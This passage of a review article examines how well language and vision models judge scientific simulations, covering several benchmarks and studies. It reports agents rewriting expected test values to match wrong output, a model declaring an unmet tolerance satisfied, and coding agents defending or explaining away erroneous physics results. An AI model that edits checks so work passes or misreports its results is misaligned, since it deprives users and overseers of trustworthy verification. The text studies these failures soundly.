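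Misleading comments greatly impaired the weakest judge, Gemini 2.5 with reasoning off. It accepted only 25 per cent of the sound solvers that carried another solver's comments, even after running them, and it withdrew some of its correct rejections of faulty solvers. Gemini 3.7 never reversed a correct verdict, and at its low setting it used execution mainly to correct its mistakes on scripts with altered comments or names. Berman and colleagues caution that better reasoning may not fully explain the difference, because the two Gemini versions differ in many ways.

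When a heat solver's comments describe waves, a judge can still run the program and see that it solves the heat equation correctly, and the question was about the physics of the solution. Rejecting the program is partly defensible, though, because this task supplies no specification and the comments are the best evidence of what the programmer intended. A careful human reviewer might also send it back.

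Other work suggests that models rely more generally on the words in code. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, replaced the names in one program with those from an unrelated program. The models' summaries then often shifted towards what the false names suggested, and neither new prompts nor further training removed the effect. The models tested, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, are now old. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested reasoning models and reported that misleading names led to more high-confidence errors.

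A yes-or-no verdict also depends on how strict the judge is. The solvers are textbook illustrations, so a strict judge may have fair complaints about even a sound one. The researchers therefore used the models' validity scores to count how often a faulty solver scored higher than its sound twin, which strictness alone can't explain. With reasoning on, running the code cut these inversions from 15 to 6 per cent for Gemini 2.5. With reasoning off, they went from 12 to 13 per cent, so the extra evidence didn't help it tell the twins apart. Gemini 3.7 made almost no inversions.

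Running the code can also mislead a good judge. Gemini 3.7 at its high setting accepted a faulty wave solver that contained a spurious force. It compared saved values from the run with the values it expected, found that they matched within a tolerance, and concluded that the solver was correct. The model had not recognized that the force didn't belong there, and the test could not reveal this. In early trials, a model rewrote a solver, introduced a defect of its own, and then reported that defect as a fault in the original. The researchers responded by showing the original code again before the final answer.

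### Right verdict, wrong fault

A judge can correctly reject a faulty program without identifying the fault. One of the faulty Burgers solvers sums the flow through each grid cell's faces with the wrong sign, so a cell gains what it should lose. Gemini 2.5 with reasoning off ran this solver, got NaN values and correctly called it invalid. But it attributed the failure to the formula for the shock speed, which was the same in the correct version. Gemini 3.7 at its high setting found the flipped sign by reading the code, then ran the solver to find the step at which the values became infinite.

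Berman and colleagues measured how common this is by having a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, grade the explanation behind every correct rejection. These are the results with reasoning on for Gemini 2.5 and at the high setting for Gemini 3.7:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty scripts rejected, out of 128 | 120 | 124 |
| Explanations that missed every real defect | 31% | 0% |
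| Explanations with a false claim about the code | 21% | 3.2% |

In the first row, the two models have similar detection rates, 94 per cent for Gemini 2.5 and 97 per cent for Gemini 3.7. If a catch counts only when the judge names at least one real defect, Gemini 2.5's rate falls to about 65 per cent, while Gemini 3.7's stays at 97. The first row is enough for someone who only wants to discard bad simulations, but anyone who wants to repair them, or who passes the judge's explanation to a coding agent, needs the stricter count.

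These percentages depend on the grader, which is an LLM judge, so the researchers had an expert in PDEs assess 20 of the explanations without seeing the grader's answers. The expert and the grader agreed in 19 cases on whether the explanation named a real defect, and in 18 on whether it made a false claim about the code. All three disagreements concerned Gemini 2.5, and the grader was harsher each time, so the 31 and 21 per cent figures may be slightly too high. With only 20 cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate of 18 in 20 runs from 70 to 97 per cent.

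The grader had a much easier task than the models it graded. It received the correct and faulty versions of each solver and a human-written note on the expected symptom, so it could find the defect by comparing the two versions. Its agreement with the expert is evidence that a model can grade explanations against an answer key, but only weak evidence that a model can judge a simulation without one.

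Mahmud found a similar split between strong and weak reviewers of circuit designs. Overall, 94 per cent of the correct rejections cited the real defect. But Llama 3.3 70B, which rejected 74 per cent of the buggy designs, correctly explained the fault in only 41 per cent of them. It also rejected 41 per cent of the correct designs, so it would reject many buggy ones by chance.

### What a reference program adds

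Some judges of simulation code do get an answer key. Wang, Negrut and colleagues (2024), in *SimBench*, asked models to write scripts for PyChrono, the Python version of an open-source simulator for machines, vehicles and robots. The benchmark has 34 physical systems with three successive requests for each, such as building a rover, placing an obstacle in its path and adding a laser sensor. An LLM judge then marks each script out of 100:

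| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Completeness | 40 |
| Correctness | 30 |
| Code quality | 10 |
| Efficiency | 10 |
| Error handling | 5 |
| Visualization | 5 |

The judge deducts 15 points for each missing essential component and 15 for each misuse of a PyChrono function that could significantly change the simulation's behaviour. It deducts 10 for each logical error, such as an incorrectly set up joint. To tune the judge's prompt, Wang and colleagues introduced common mistakes into five copies of each of five expert scripts. They revised the prompt until the judge ranked a small group of models in the same order as experts did.

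They then compared three versions of the judge. One was given an expert's script for the same task and an excerpt from the PyChrono documentation, another only the expert's script, and the third only the documentation. They compared the judges' scores with whether human experts found that each script passed its functional tests. Across 1,938 scripts from 19 models, the judge with both kinds of reference material had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the test results, where 1 means the rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.57 for the judge with only the expert's script, and 0.49 for a simple check of whether Python could parse the script.

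The judge that had only documentation gave scores that had a correlation of 0.94 with ROUGE, a measure of how much text a script shares with the expert's version, even though this judge didn't have that version. ROUGE had a correlation of only 0.15 with the test results. The judge seems to have given higher scores to scripts that looked like typical PyChrono code. It gave GPT-4o the second-highest average of the 19 models, although GPT-4o's scripts passed only 2 per cent of their tests, the lowest rate of any model. The judge that had both kinds of reference material ranked GPT-4o thirteenth.

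A correlation of 0.69 makes the score useful for ranking the models that write the scripts, but not safe for judging a single simulation. Under this rubric, a tidy script with one serious misuse of a function gets 85, while a script that simulates the system correctly can drop to 75 if it is hard to read, repeats calculations and handles no errors. The rubric also has no pass mark, so the scores don't provide a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Most people who run a new simulation also don't have an expert's script for the same task.

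### Longer programs and quieter faults

Gemini 3.7's results on Solver2System are impressive, but they come from programs of about one page that solve textbook equations, with faults that often ruin the output. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. Mahmud compared the two kinds on the same 42 circuit designs. The 12 reviewers missed real bugs made by language models in 28 of 504 cases, and planted bugs in 9 of 504. A planted bug usually changes one visible symbol, whereas a real one is part of model-written code that looks right.

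Castro, Schuchert and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices*, found that less obvious errors are harder to catch. They planted four errors in the written specification of a device that turns carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide, one error per copy, and had Claude Opus 4.8 build a simulation from each copy. Claude's task was to build the simulations, not judge them, but it could still have noticed that the physics was wrong. It caught a reversed sign and a wrong unit unaided. It found a missing term in a conservation law only after a hint, even though that error made the equations unsolvable.

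The agent never found the fourth error, a missing correction for how slowly substances diffuse through porous material. The equations converged, and electric charge balanced to about two parts in a hundred billion. A later step fitted the reaction rates to measured data, which compensated for most of the error, so the finished model still matched the experiment, although one rate parameter was 41 per cent lower than in every other build. Only one diagnostic value fell at the edge of its expected range, and the agent explained it away. Castro and colleagues conclude that detection depended on whether the specification contradicted itself, not on how serious the error was. The two errors that the agent caught unaided contradicted other statements in the text, but the diffusion correction was left out throughout, so its absence created no contradiction.

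Long programs are also hard to check. *spectroxide* (Baker, Liu and Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes a solver for small distortions in the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. Claude Code wrote the whole program, about 12,000 lines, in early 2026, along with more than 950 tests. The physicists found five physics errors that had passed every test. One made a radiation process about a hundred billion times too weak, but 375 tests missed it because the relevant expected values came from the program's own output. When the physicists questioned the program's results, Claude gave plausible reasons why the results were right.

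Baker and colleagues had more success with separate review agents, which they told that somebody else had written the code and that the aim was a critical rebuttal. The agents found real faults, including two energy calculations that used mismatched integration methods, but they also raised false alarms that a physicist had to dismiss.

They missed an error in the temperature of the electrons. The expansion of the universe cools electrons slightly, and Claude had written the cooling term so that it vanished when nothing else disturbed them. The effect on the radiation is a few parts in a billion, far below the disturbances of about one part in 100,000 that the tests used. A physicist noticed the mistake in the formula in the draft paper. After Claude corrected it, the physicists asked the review agents to audit that part of the code specifically, and the agents reported no remaining problems.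 A comparison with published tables from an established solver then showed a discrepancy, which the development agent dismissed as expected behaviour. The agent traced the discrepancy to a second error in the same cooling term only after a physicist checked how the electron temperature changed over time.

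## Can a model tell from plots and animations that a result is implausible?

In the Solver2System tests, models detected faults more often in tables of computed values than in code. A simulation's output can therefore be better evidence than its code, but most outputs are too large for a model to read as numbers. In *OpenSeeSimE*, a benchmark of simulation images, Ezemba, Pohl and colleagues note that even a modest simulation produces more data than the best language models can take in at once. A picture compresses the values into something a VLM can read. Pictures can also be easier to obtain. Shende and Camburn had trouble extracting numbers from generated programs, which store their data in different ways, but every program draws an animation.

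### The visual gate of AI CFD Scientist

In AI CFD Scientist, which Somasekharan and colleagues built, a VLM must inspect pictures of each result before the system uses it. In their experiments, published in May 2026, GPT-5.5 did all the language and vision work. The gate has five steps:

1. An agent reads the simulation's files and the written requirement, then chooses which quantities to plot and whether to compare them with reference data.
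2. Another agent writes a plotting script and renders the figures.
3. The VLM checks that the figures are readable, and the system redraws any that are not.
4. In a separate call, the VLM looks for the expected flow features and decides whether the figures fit the requirement.
5. The verdict is to proceed, revise or rerun. For a rejected run, the system rewrites the requirement and may borrow solver settings from a similar case that worked.

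The agents may not swap the variable under study or relax the success criteria to make a failing case pass. Each case takes 10 to 15 minutes and 2 to 11 model calls.

AI CFD Scientist produced the wrong-signed value mentioned earlier for the point where the flow rejoins the wall behind a step. Two other AI systems given the same task put that point 6.5 to 7.8 step heights downstream. AI CFD Scientist ran four turbulence models, and its script returned a small negative number for each, with three of the numbers identical. The gate flagged the script, and the system did not rank the turbulence models.

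A flag doesn't always mean an error, though. In a study of seven jets, the gate flagged one whose average speed along the centreline was only 30 per cent of its peak, compared with 60 to 90 per cent for the others. The system suggested that the jet might have bent sideways or become unsteady, but nobody investigated. The study was meant to find out how such jets oscillate, so the odd case may have been correct.

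Somasekharan and colleagues also report that the gate caught 7 of 21 cases in these production studies. They don't make clear whether the 21 were silent failures or all the runs that had passed the earlier checks, so the figure can't be used as a detection rate.

### Sixteen planted faults and four clean controls

For a controlled test, the researchers took four simulations that the gate had accepted: a jet, flow over a step, flow over a row of hills and flow in a channel. They made five copies of each simulation, planted a different fault in each of four copies and left the fifth unchanged. The VLM then judged each copy in a single call.

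| Condition | What the researchers did | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Missing output | Deleted post-processing files or the last two saved time steps | 4 of 4 |
| Wrong magnitude | Changed the requirement to demand a value the flow could not reach | 4 of 4 |
| Broken post-processing | Replaced output data with zeros | 4 of 4 |
| Unfinished run | Cut the run to a tenth of its length or less | 2 of 4 |
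| Clean control | Nothing | 4 of 4 |

The gate detected 14 of the 16 faults (88 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 64 to 97 per cent), but it also flagged all four clean controls. Both of the cases it accepted were faulty. The paper reports an F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, of 82 per cent. Flagging all 20 cases without looking at them would have scored 89 per cent.

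Somasekharan and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the test set-up. The requirements for the controls mentioned outputs, such as a frequency spectrum, that the reduced set of figures didn't include, and the VLM correctly flagged this. In normal use the system renders more figures, and the gate had accepted the original versions of these four cases, so its usual false-alarm rate must be lower, though the test doesn't measure by how much. The test also counted any flag on a faulty case as a detection, whatever reason the VLM gave, so missing figures may explain some of the 14 detections too.

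None of the 16 faults was a complete, plausible flow field with the wrong physics. The missing and zeroed outputs left obvious gaps, and the wrong-magnitude cases changed only the request, not the flow field. No case had a wrong boundary condition, viscosity or equation, so the test doesn't show whether a model can catch errors like those in the MOOSE diffusion example.

The unfinished runs are the closest to plausible results, because they show a real flow that hasn't settled. The gate missed two of them, the jet and the channel. In both, the researchers had also changed the end time in the settings to match the shortened run, so the simulation appeared complete. The prompt contained no question about whether the end time was late enough. The researchers propose a programmed check that the flow has stopped changing, which would run before the VLM is shown anything.

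The hill study includes a flow field that looks plausible but has the wrong physics. Air flowing over a hill separates behind the crest and reattaches to the floor further on. The simulation, which used a standard turbulence model, predicted reattachment at 7.73 hill heights along the floor, while a far more detailed reference simulation predicted it at 4.51. The streamlines would show the expected separated region behind the hill, but it extends about 70 per cent too far. The gate had accepted a case from this study. The user had supplied reference data, so the system could plot the two friction curves together and measure the disagreement, but most new simulations have no reference curve.

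### Judging an animation from eight frames

Shende and Camburn's judge has a harder task, because it must assess motion. First, another agent turns the user's request into technical requirements and a list of criteria, such as whether a wave travels smoothly from left to right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then marks the eight frames against these criteria, and the system combines the marks into a score for physical accuracy. If the score is below the target, a smaller model decides whether the requirements or the code are at fault, and the system tries again. It makes up to ten attempts, stops after three without improvement, and returns the best one.

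The results by domain are mostly descriptive:

| Domain | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid dynamics | Heavy fluid sinking through light fluid; shallow-water waves | Reached the target |
| Fluid dynamics | Convection driven by heat and salt | Reached the target after several attempts |
| Electromagnetism | Wave propagation | Reached the target |
| Wave physics | A solitary wave that keeps its shape | Reached the target |
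| Statistical mechanics | A gas of colliding hard spheres | Reached the target |
| Chemical physics | Gray–Scott pattern formation | Fell short |
| Thermodynamics | Bubble formation | No separate result |
| Not physics | Population growth in South-East Asia | Reached the target |

In preliminary tests on seven scenarios, the average score was 91 per cent, and six of the seven reached the target of 85. But these scores came from the judge itself. The system regenerated each animation until the judge approved it, and the researchers then counted that approval as success, so a judge that missed every error would have produced even higher scores. The solitary wave has an exact formula, so the researchers could have checked at least that case numerically.

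The baseline, a 40 per cent success rate for GPT-4 from a 2023 study of different problems, is also weak. The only human assessment is Shende and Camburn's own comparison of four scenarios. They considered the system's animation correct in all four, and the animation from a single request to a model wrong in three of them. One of the wrong animations was physically plausible but showed heat in its steady state, when the request was for how heat spreads over time. Showing the failed animations to the judge would have tested whether it could catch such errors.

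The one failure was a false alarm, in which the judge marked down an animation of the Gray–Scott system that Shende and Camburn considered correct. In this system, two chemicals react and spread to form spots and stripes. The judge penalized the animation for not conserving energy, but the system dissipates energy. Because the criterion was wrong, seeing the animation more accurately would not have prevented the error. The salt and heat simulation posed a different problem, since it changed so slowly that the judge at first described it as static.

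Eight still frames also give too little information to check some criteria, such as the paper's example of whether particles conserve momentum when they collide. The judge would need the particles' masses and their velocities just before and after each collision. The frames show only positions, at moments that may be far from any collision. The paper nevertheless lists momentum conservation among the behaviours that the model successfully identified.

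### From time series to a credibility score

Shrikant, Andelfinger and Cai (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Credibility Scoring for Simulation Models from Raw Time-Series via Automatic Visualization*, describe a more systematic route from pictures to a verdict. Their system, AutoCred, uses ChatGPT-5.1 and needs a description of the simulation and the recorded values from several runs. The model first turns the description into a structured list of variables, mechanisms, assumptions and expected behaviours. From this list it derives indicators, each with a weight, and writes a script that draws the same diagnostic plots for every run. It then writes down what each plot shows and uses these notes to score each indicator from 0 to 1. A further step checks that the indicators, weights and scores are consistent. Finally, the system computes the credibility score

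C = (1/R) Σᵣ Σₖ wₖ sₖ⁽ʳ⁾

where R is the number of runs, wₖ is the weight of indicator k, and sₖ⁽ʳ⁾ is its score in run r. The weights add up to 1.

In one simulation of flocking birds, the indicators were alignment (weight 0.35, score 0.96), cohesion (weight 0.30, score 0.94), avoiding collisions (weight 0.20, score 0.93) and turning behaviour (weight 0.15, score 0.95). The weighted total is 0.95. A reader can trace each part of the total to a written observation about a plot, which isn't possible with a single overall verdict.

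The researchers ran AutoCred seven times on each configuration:

| Simulation | Configuration | Credibility score |
|---|---|---|
| Wolves and sheep | Both species survive | 94–95% |
| Wolves and sheep | Wolves die out early | 9–11% |
| Flocking | Realistic rules | 94–96% |
| Flocking | Four distorted sets of rules | 10–31% |
| Asset prices | Volatility varies, as intended | 96–98% |
| Asset prices | Constant volatility | 21–22% |
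| Asset prices | Required effect absent | 84–87% |

Most of the distorted configurations got very low scores, and repeated runs gave nearly the same result. The last row is more worrying. The researchers required the simulation to show a leverage effect, in which falling prices raise volatility more than rising prices do. The simulated data can't contain this effect because the underlying formula treats rises and falls alike, yet the score dropped by only about 11 points. When the description disclosed that the formula was symmetric, the score rose to 91–93 per cent, because the model treated the requirement as incompatible with the simulation. Shrikant and colleagues regard this as correct behaviour, but a user who needed the leverage effect would get a score above 90 per cent for a simulation that lacks it.

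A weighted average makes such results likely, because a failed indicator can lower the score by no more than its weight. If the simulated birds had constantly overlapped and the collision indicator had scored zero, the flock would still have scored 76 per cent. A wrong boundary condition could make a heat simulation useless but lower its score just as little. The consistency check wouldn't necessarily help, because it works from the scores and the description. A misread plot could pass if the scores matched the misreading.

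AutoCred also did well against human labels on 50 snapshots of simulated swarms. The geometric mean of the probability it gave the correct label was roughly 76 to 86 per cent, depending on the behaviour. But none of the tests involved a PDE, and most of the faulty configurations changed the behaviour drastically, which makes them more like the blown-up solvers in Solver2System than a small error such as a rod with a conductivity of 1.1.

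### Reading simulation images

All of these judges depend on a VLM's ability to read a scientific image, and OpenSeeSimE tests that ability separately. Ezemba and colleagues started with ten tutorial simulations from Ansys, a commercial simulation package. Five were structural, including a hip implant and a pressure vessel, and five were of fluids, including a bent pipe and a heat sink. They varied five parameters, with four values each, to produce 4⁵ = 1,024 variants of each simulation, and asked ten questions about each variant, on both images and videos. *OpenSeeSimE-Structural* contains 102,678 questions and *OpenSeeSimE-Fluid* contains 98,326. A program computed the correct answers from the solver's data.

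The ten models tested had overall accuracies of 29 to 47 per cent. Guessing would score about 34 per cent on the image questions, given the mix of types. These are the image results for two leading models of 2025 and one very small one, in per cent:

| Model and domain | Yes or no | Multiple choice | Locating a maximum or minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, fluids | 55 | 33 | 25 |
| GPT-5, structures | 61 | 33 | 46 |
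| Claude Sonnet 4.5, fluids | 58 | 43 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, structures | 50 | 28 | 42 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, fluids | 60 | 50 | 28 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, structures | 85 | 12 | 35 |
| Guessing | 50 | 25 | 25 |

The small model's 85 per cent probably doesn't show skill. Two other weak models scored 84 to 85 per cent on the same questions, which could happen if all three nearly always gave the same answer and that answer was usually right. The location questions on fluids provide stronger evidence that models repeat one answer. InternVL-3.5-1B and Llama-3.2-11B each got exactly 2,967 of 9,943 right, which is unlikely unless both kept choosing the same letter.

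The location questions are the most relevant to a judge, because a model that can't find the hottest point can't notice when that point is in the wrong place. Each image has four labelled points, and the model must say which one marks the maximum or minimum. The maximum is usually the reddest of the four. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no better than chance on fluids, though they did clearly better on structures. Models often described the image correctly but failed to use the description. For example, one explained that red and the "Max" label indicated the largest displacement, but never chose a point.

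Models also had trouble with values printed on the image. When asked how the flow speed compares with the speed of sound, InternVL-3.5-1B often refused to answer for lack of information, even though the image showed the speeds. Models also had to work out how many times larger the maximum is than the minimum by reading two numbers from the colour bar and dividing. The prompt may have misled them on this question, because its worked example gave "more than 1,000 times" as the correct answer for values from 7 billion to 1.6 trillion, but the ratio is only about 229.

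Some of the reference answers are also debatable. The program reports a stagnant zone if a small share of the points has a speed below a millionth of a metre per second. Fluid in contact with a wall doesn't move, so if the data include points on the walls, almost any flow would count as having a stagnant zone, and an engineer who answered "no" would be marked wrong. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and all the models are now at least a year old, so the low scores are good evidence that the VLMs of 2025 read simulation images badly under these conditions, but not that current ones do. The benchmark also contains no planted faults, so it tests how well models read simulation images, which a judge needs to do, but not whether they can detect faults.

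### Everyday physics in video

*PhysVista* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) asked 16 VLMs to rate the physical plausibility of real and AI-generated videos of everyday scenes on a scale from 1 to 5. The rank correlation with the reference ratings was 0.61 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.57 for Claude Opus 5.5, up from 0.33 for GPT-5.2 and 0.45 for Claude Opus 4.6. When the models had to pick the more plausible of two videos, the best score was only 59 per cent, and GPT-6 Sol scored 54. Some weaker models gave most videos the highest rating, real or generated, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 tended to give the lowest. A model that defaults to the highest rating looks accurate on real videos, just as a judge that approves every simulation looks accurate if it is tested only on sound ones.

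The improvement suggests that VLMs are getting better at noticing physical oddities, but this is only indirect evidence of how well they judge simulation plots. A glass that falls upwards is wrong in any setting, and a model's training data includes many falling glasses. A temperature map shows no familiar objects, and whether it is right depends on the conductivity, the boundary conditions and the scale. AI-generated videos also tend to break physical laws visibly, while a simulation with the wrong coefficient can obey them all.

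### What an image cannot show

Even a perfect reader of images can't recover information that rendering discards, and rendering discards it in several ways, starting with the colour scale. If a plot spaces 256 colours evenly over values from 1 to 1,000, each colour covers about four units. Everything from 1 to nearly 5 then appears in the same blue, and a nearly fivefold error in that range can be invisible. A single bad value can make this much worse. If one grid cell holds a number 100 times the true maximum and the scale stretches to fit it, the real solution is squeezed into two or three colours. A scale that adapts to the data also hides a uniform error, such as the one in the rod with a conductivity of 1.1.

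Plots of long time series can also hide detail. AutoCred's asset-price simulations had a million steps. In a plot 1,000 pixels wide, each column of pixels represents 1,000 steps, so a brief disturbance may appear only as a slightly taller line.

The choice of what to plot can also hide an error. In the porous-rock example, the pressure map hid the permeability error, but a plot of flow speed with a labelled scale would have exposed it. In AI CFD Scientist, a language model chooses what to plot, so if it picks pressure, the VLM has no evidence of the error. Somasekharan and colleagues include wrong variables and zooms that hide the phenomenon among the failures their gate should catch, but they rely on a person to confirm that acceptable figures are also the right ones. In three dimensions, the viewing angle matters too. Ezemba and colleagues note that the point of greatest stress may be edge-on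 or hidden from view.

A judge that sees only sampled frames of an animation misses whatever happens between them. Eight frames spread over a ten-second animation are 1.25 seconds apart. Shende and Camburn's system scales oscillations to between 0.1 and 5 cycles per second so that people can see them. At 0.8 cycles per second, a wave completes one cycle between frames and looks frozen. At 0.7, it completes seven-eighths of a cycle, which looks the same as moving back by one-eighth. A wave that correctly travels from left to right would then appear to travel from right to left, and the judge could reasonably fail it.

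More frames reduce the problem, but the choice of frames still matters. For the video questions in OpenSeeSimE, Ezemba and colleagues gave models 32 of the 200 frames and always included the middle one, because they knew the structures bend furthest then. Someone checking a new simulation may not know when the critical moment occurs or whether there is one.

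## Can a model judge whether the numbers are accurate enough?

On a grid of four intervals, the rod simulation converges to a smooth curve whose midpoint temperature is 5.3 per cent too high. Estimating that error takes an exact answer or a run on another grid. A judge with only the finished run can at best notice that four intervals are very few. To estimate the error, it has to request a second run or start one itself.

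The judge then needs three skills. First, it has to choose a test, deciding which setting to change, by how much, and which result to watch. Second, it has to compare the numbers, such as midpoint temperatures of 1.0530 on four intervals and 1.0130 on eight. Third, it has to interpret the difference, which is 0.040 in this example. With a second-order method, the error left on the finer grid is only about a third of that, or 0.013. Models have made mistakes even in comparing the numbers, but most of the recorded failures come from the choice of test.

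### Scoring against a reference solution

Accuracy is easiest to score when someone already has the answer. Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *CFDLLMBench*, asked models to write 24 Python programs for fluid and heat problems and to set up 126 OpenFOAM cases. Each problem has a reference solution, and the benchmark compares the two at the final time with a normalized squared error:

NMSE = 100 × Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σyᵢ²

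Here yᵢ is the reference value at point i and ŷᵢ is the model's. An NMSE of up to 10 per cent earns full marks, and one of up to 30 per cent earns half. The limits are looser than they sound because NMSE squares the errors. A result that is 31 per cent too high everywhere has an NMSE of 9.6 per cent and gets full marks.

The Python programs must also pass a convergence test, which requires the error to fall as the grid and time step get finer. The best model of 2025 met every requirement on only 14 per cent of these problems. For the OpenFOAM cases, which have no convergence test, the best success rate was 34 per cent.

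Even with a reference, the convergence test can pass a wrong program. Suppose the rod's file has a conductivity of 0.9 instead of 1. The midpoint is 17.0 per cent too hot on four intervals and 12.6 per cent too hot on eight. The error has fallen, and the NMSE is below 3 per cent on both grids, so the program gets full marks. But further refinement never brings the error below 11 per cent. The mistake can be detected from the observed order of convergence, which is about 0.4 instead of 2.

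Without a reference, the value of yᵢ in the formula is unknown. The usual substitute is the same program's answer on a finer grid. The difference between the two answers shows only how much the result still changes as the grid is refined, so the judge has to infer from it how far the result is from the truth.

### What agents check before they submit

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, a finite-element study from November 2026, examined how models test numerical code when they can't see the reference implementation. Its 17 tasks cover topics such as metals that deform permanently, thin plates that bend, bonded surfaces that pull apart and solid blocks that vibrate. Each task specifies a Python function in detail. Six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted every task five times in each of two set-ups, both of which let them run, test and revise their code.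 The researchers compared each submitted function with the reference implementation on a fixed set of inputs.

Of the 926 submissions the models completed, 249 (27 per cent) were wrong, even though the agents had run their own checks and considered the work finished. Based on the published counts, the error rate ranged from 12 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 41 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna. The errors were coding mistakes rather than the result of coarse grids, but like a judge of numerical accuracy, the agents had to choose their own tests and decide from them whether the numbers were right.

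To find out what was wrong with the tests, the researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 label the weaknesses behind each faulty submission. The three judges chose identical sets of labels in 104 cases. GPT-6 Astra decided the other 145 after reading the evidence and the judges' reasons, with instructions not to follow the majority. A case could have several labels:

| Weakness | Share of the 249 | Example |
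|---|---|---|
| Tests covered too few situations | 73% | The agent tested a vibrating solid only on a perfect cube, and the code failed on a distorted mesh |
| Tests checked only general properties | 70% | The agent took a symmetric stiffness matrix as proof that the formulation was right |
| Tests shared the code's mistake | 29% | The agent misread a material parameter and used the same misreading to compute the expected answers |
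| Agent changed the test to fit the result | 12% | The agent replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output |
| Agent changed the code after testing | 6% | An untested revision produced negative accumulated plastic strain |
| Tests accepted almost any answer | 4% | The tolerance was larger than the expected displacement, so an answer of zero would have passed |

The agents failed far more often by choosing tests that a wrong program could pass than by using loose tolerances, which were rare.

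Before adjudication, agreement on the labels for the two most common weaknesses was decent but not high, with Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) at 0.61 and 0.67. The researchers read more than 20 of the agents' records to develop the categories, but they don't report checking the final labels against human ones. The judges saw only faulty submissions. Correct ones may have had equally thin tests, so the table doesn't show that thin tests predict errors.

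In a separate part of the study, fifteen models wrote tests without running them. A test succeeded if it accepted the reference implementation and rejected the faulty versions chosen for it. Claude Fable 5.1 was the best at writing the functions themselves, with 87 per cent correct on the first attempt, but only 50 per cent of its tests succeeded. GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate on tests, at 83 per cent. A model that computes the right answer may therefore still be a poor choice for checking other answers.

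Another setup split the work between a coder and a tester. The tester could run the coder's program but not read it. It wrote tests from the specification and sent back written criticism, and only it could approve a submission. In one case, Fable was the coder and Astra was the tester. Fable's first program for a stretched rubber-like material matched an exact solution to about 10⁻¹¹, but this was an easy test because that solution stretches the material uniformly. Astra tried other loads and meshes and found two errors. One was a wrong derivative, which showed up when Astra shifted the whole boundary sideways and an interior point didn't move with it.

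The testers eventually approved all 170 submissions, of which 16 (9 per cent) were wrong. This rate is not directly comparable with the 27 per cent, because these coders were stronger to begin with. Fable got 11 of 85 functions wrong in one attempt without running anything, and 10 wrong with Astra as its tester. Astra improved much more with Fable as its tester, from 15 wrong to 6.

Fifteen of the 16 wrong approvals came from two tasks that require the shape functions of an unusual plate element. On those two tasks, 15 of the 20 approved programs were wrong, compared with 1 of 150 on the other 15 tasks. For problems that models can usually solve, the tester's approval was therefore strong evidence that a program was correct, but it was very weak evidence for problems they can't.

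### Choosing settings for an accuracy target

*SimulCost* (Cao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose numerical settings and gave them a test to check their choices, whereas the agents in the finite-element study had to invent their own tests. The main experiments used 11 simulators of heat, fluids, solids and plasmas. In each task, the model received an accuracy target and chose a setting, such as the number of grid cells, the time step or the tolerance at which the solver stops. A tool typically ran the simulation twice, once with the model's choice and once with a finer setting, such as twice as many cells, then returned the difference between the runs and a verdict on whether they had converged.

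For most settings, Cao and colleagues found the reference answer with a simple scan, starting coarse and refining in fixed steps until two successive runs agreed to within the target. A model succeeded if its simulation matched the scan's result closely enough. With a single guess, the five models succeeded on 45 to 62 per cent of tasks, and the average fell from 64 per cent at the loosest target to 39 per cent at the strictest. With up to ten tries, they succeeded on 66 to 81 per cent, and the strictness of the target hardly mattered. But these repeated tries used 1.5 to 2.7 times as much computation as the scan, so the researchers recommend that the model call a scan instead of searching by itself.

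The models included GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and all five date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates say little about current ones. The logs are still useful, because they show how a judgment about convergence can go wrong even when a tool does the arithmetic. In one, a model had to choose the grid spacing for the steady temperature of a plate, with a target difference of at most 0.0003:

| Run | Spacing | Difference from the finer run |
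|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.004940 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.001285 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.000856 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.000307 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.000359 |
| 6 | 0.023 | 0.000548 |
| 7 | 0.0245 | 0.000308 |
| 8 | 0.0248 | 0.000307 |

The model then stopped and stated that 0.000307 met the tolerance of 0.0003, although the tool had just reported that the run had not converged. A miss of 2 per cent would rarely matter in practice, but the way the model searched was a more serious problem. Each halving of the spacing, from 0.1 to 0.05 to 0.025, had cut the difference by a factor of about four, as a second-order method should. One more halving would have brought it to about 0.00008, well within the target. Instead, the model changed the spacing only slightly. Judging by the logged amount of computation, the spacings 0.025, 0.0245 and 0.0248 all produced the same grid of 41 by 41 points, so the last two runs repeated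 the first.

In another log, the tool's verdict was misleading. The model set the solver's stopping tolerance to 0.1, which was so loose that the solver stopped after one iteration. The tool repeated the run with a tolerance ten times stricter, but the solver again stopped after one iteration. The tool reported convergence because the two results were identical, but agreement between two runs is evidence of accuracy only if the second could have come out differently. The model accepted the verdict and stopped, although the output listed the number of iterations. Like the two unfinished runs that AI CFD Scientist's visual gate missed, this run only appeared complete.

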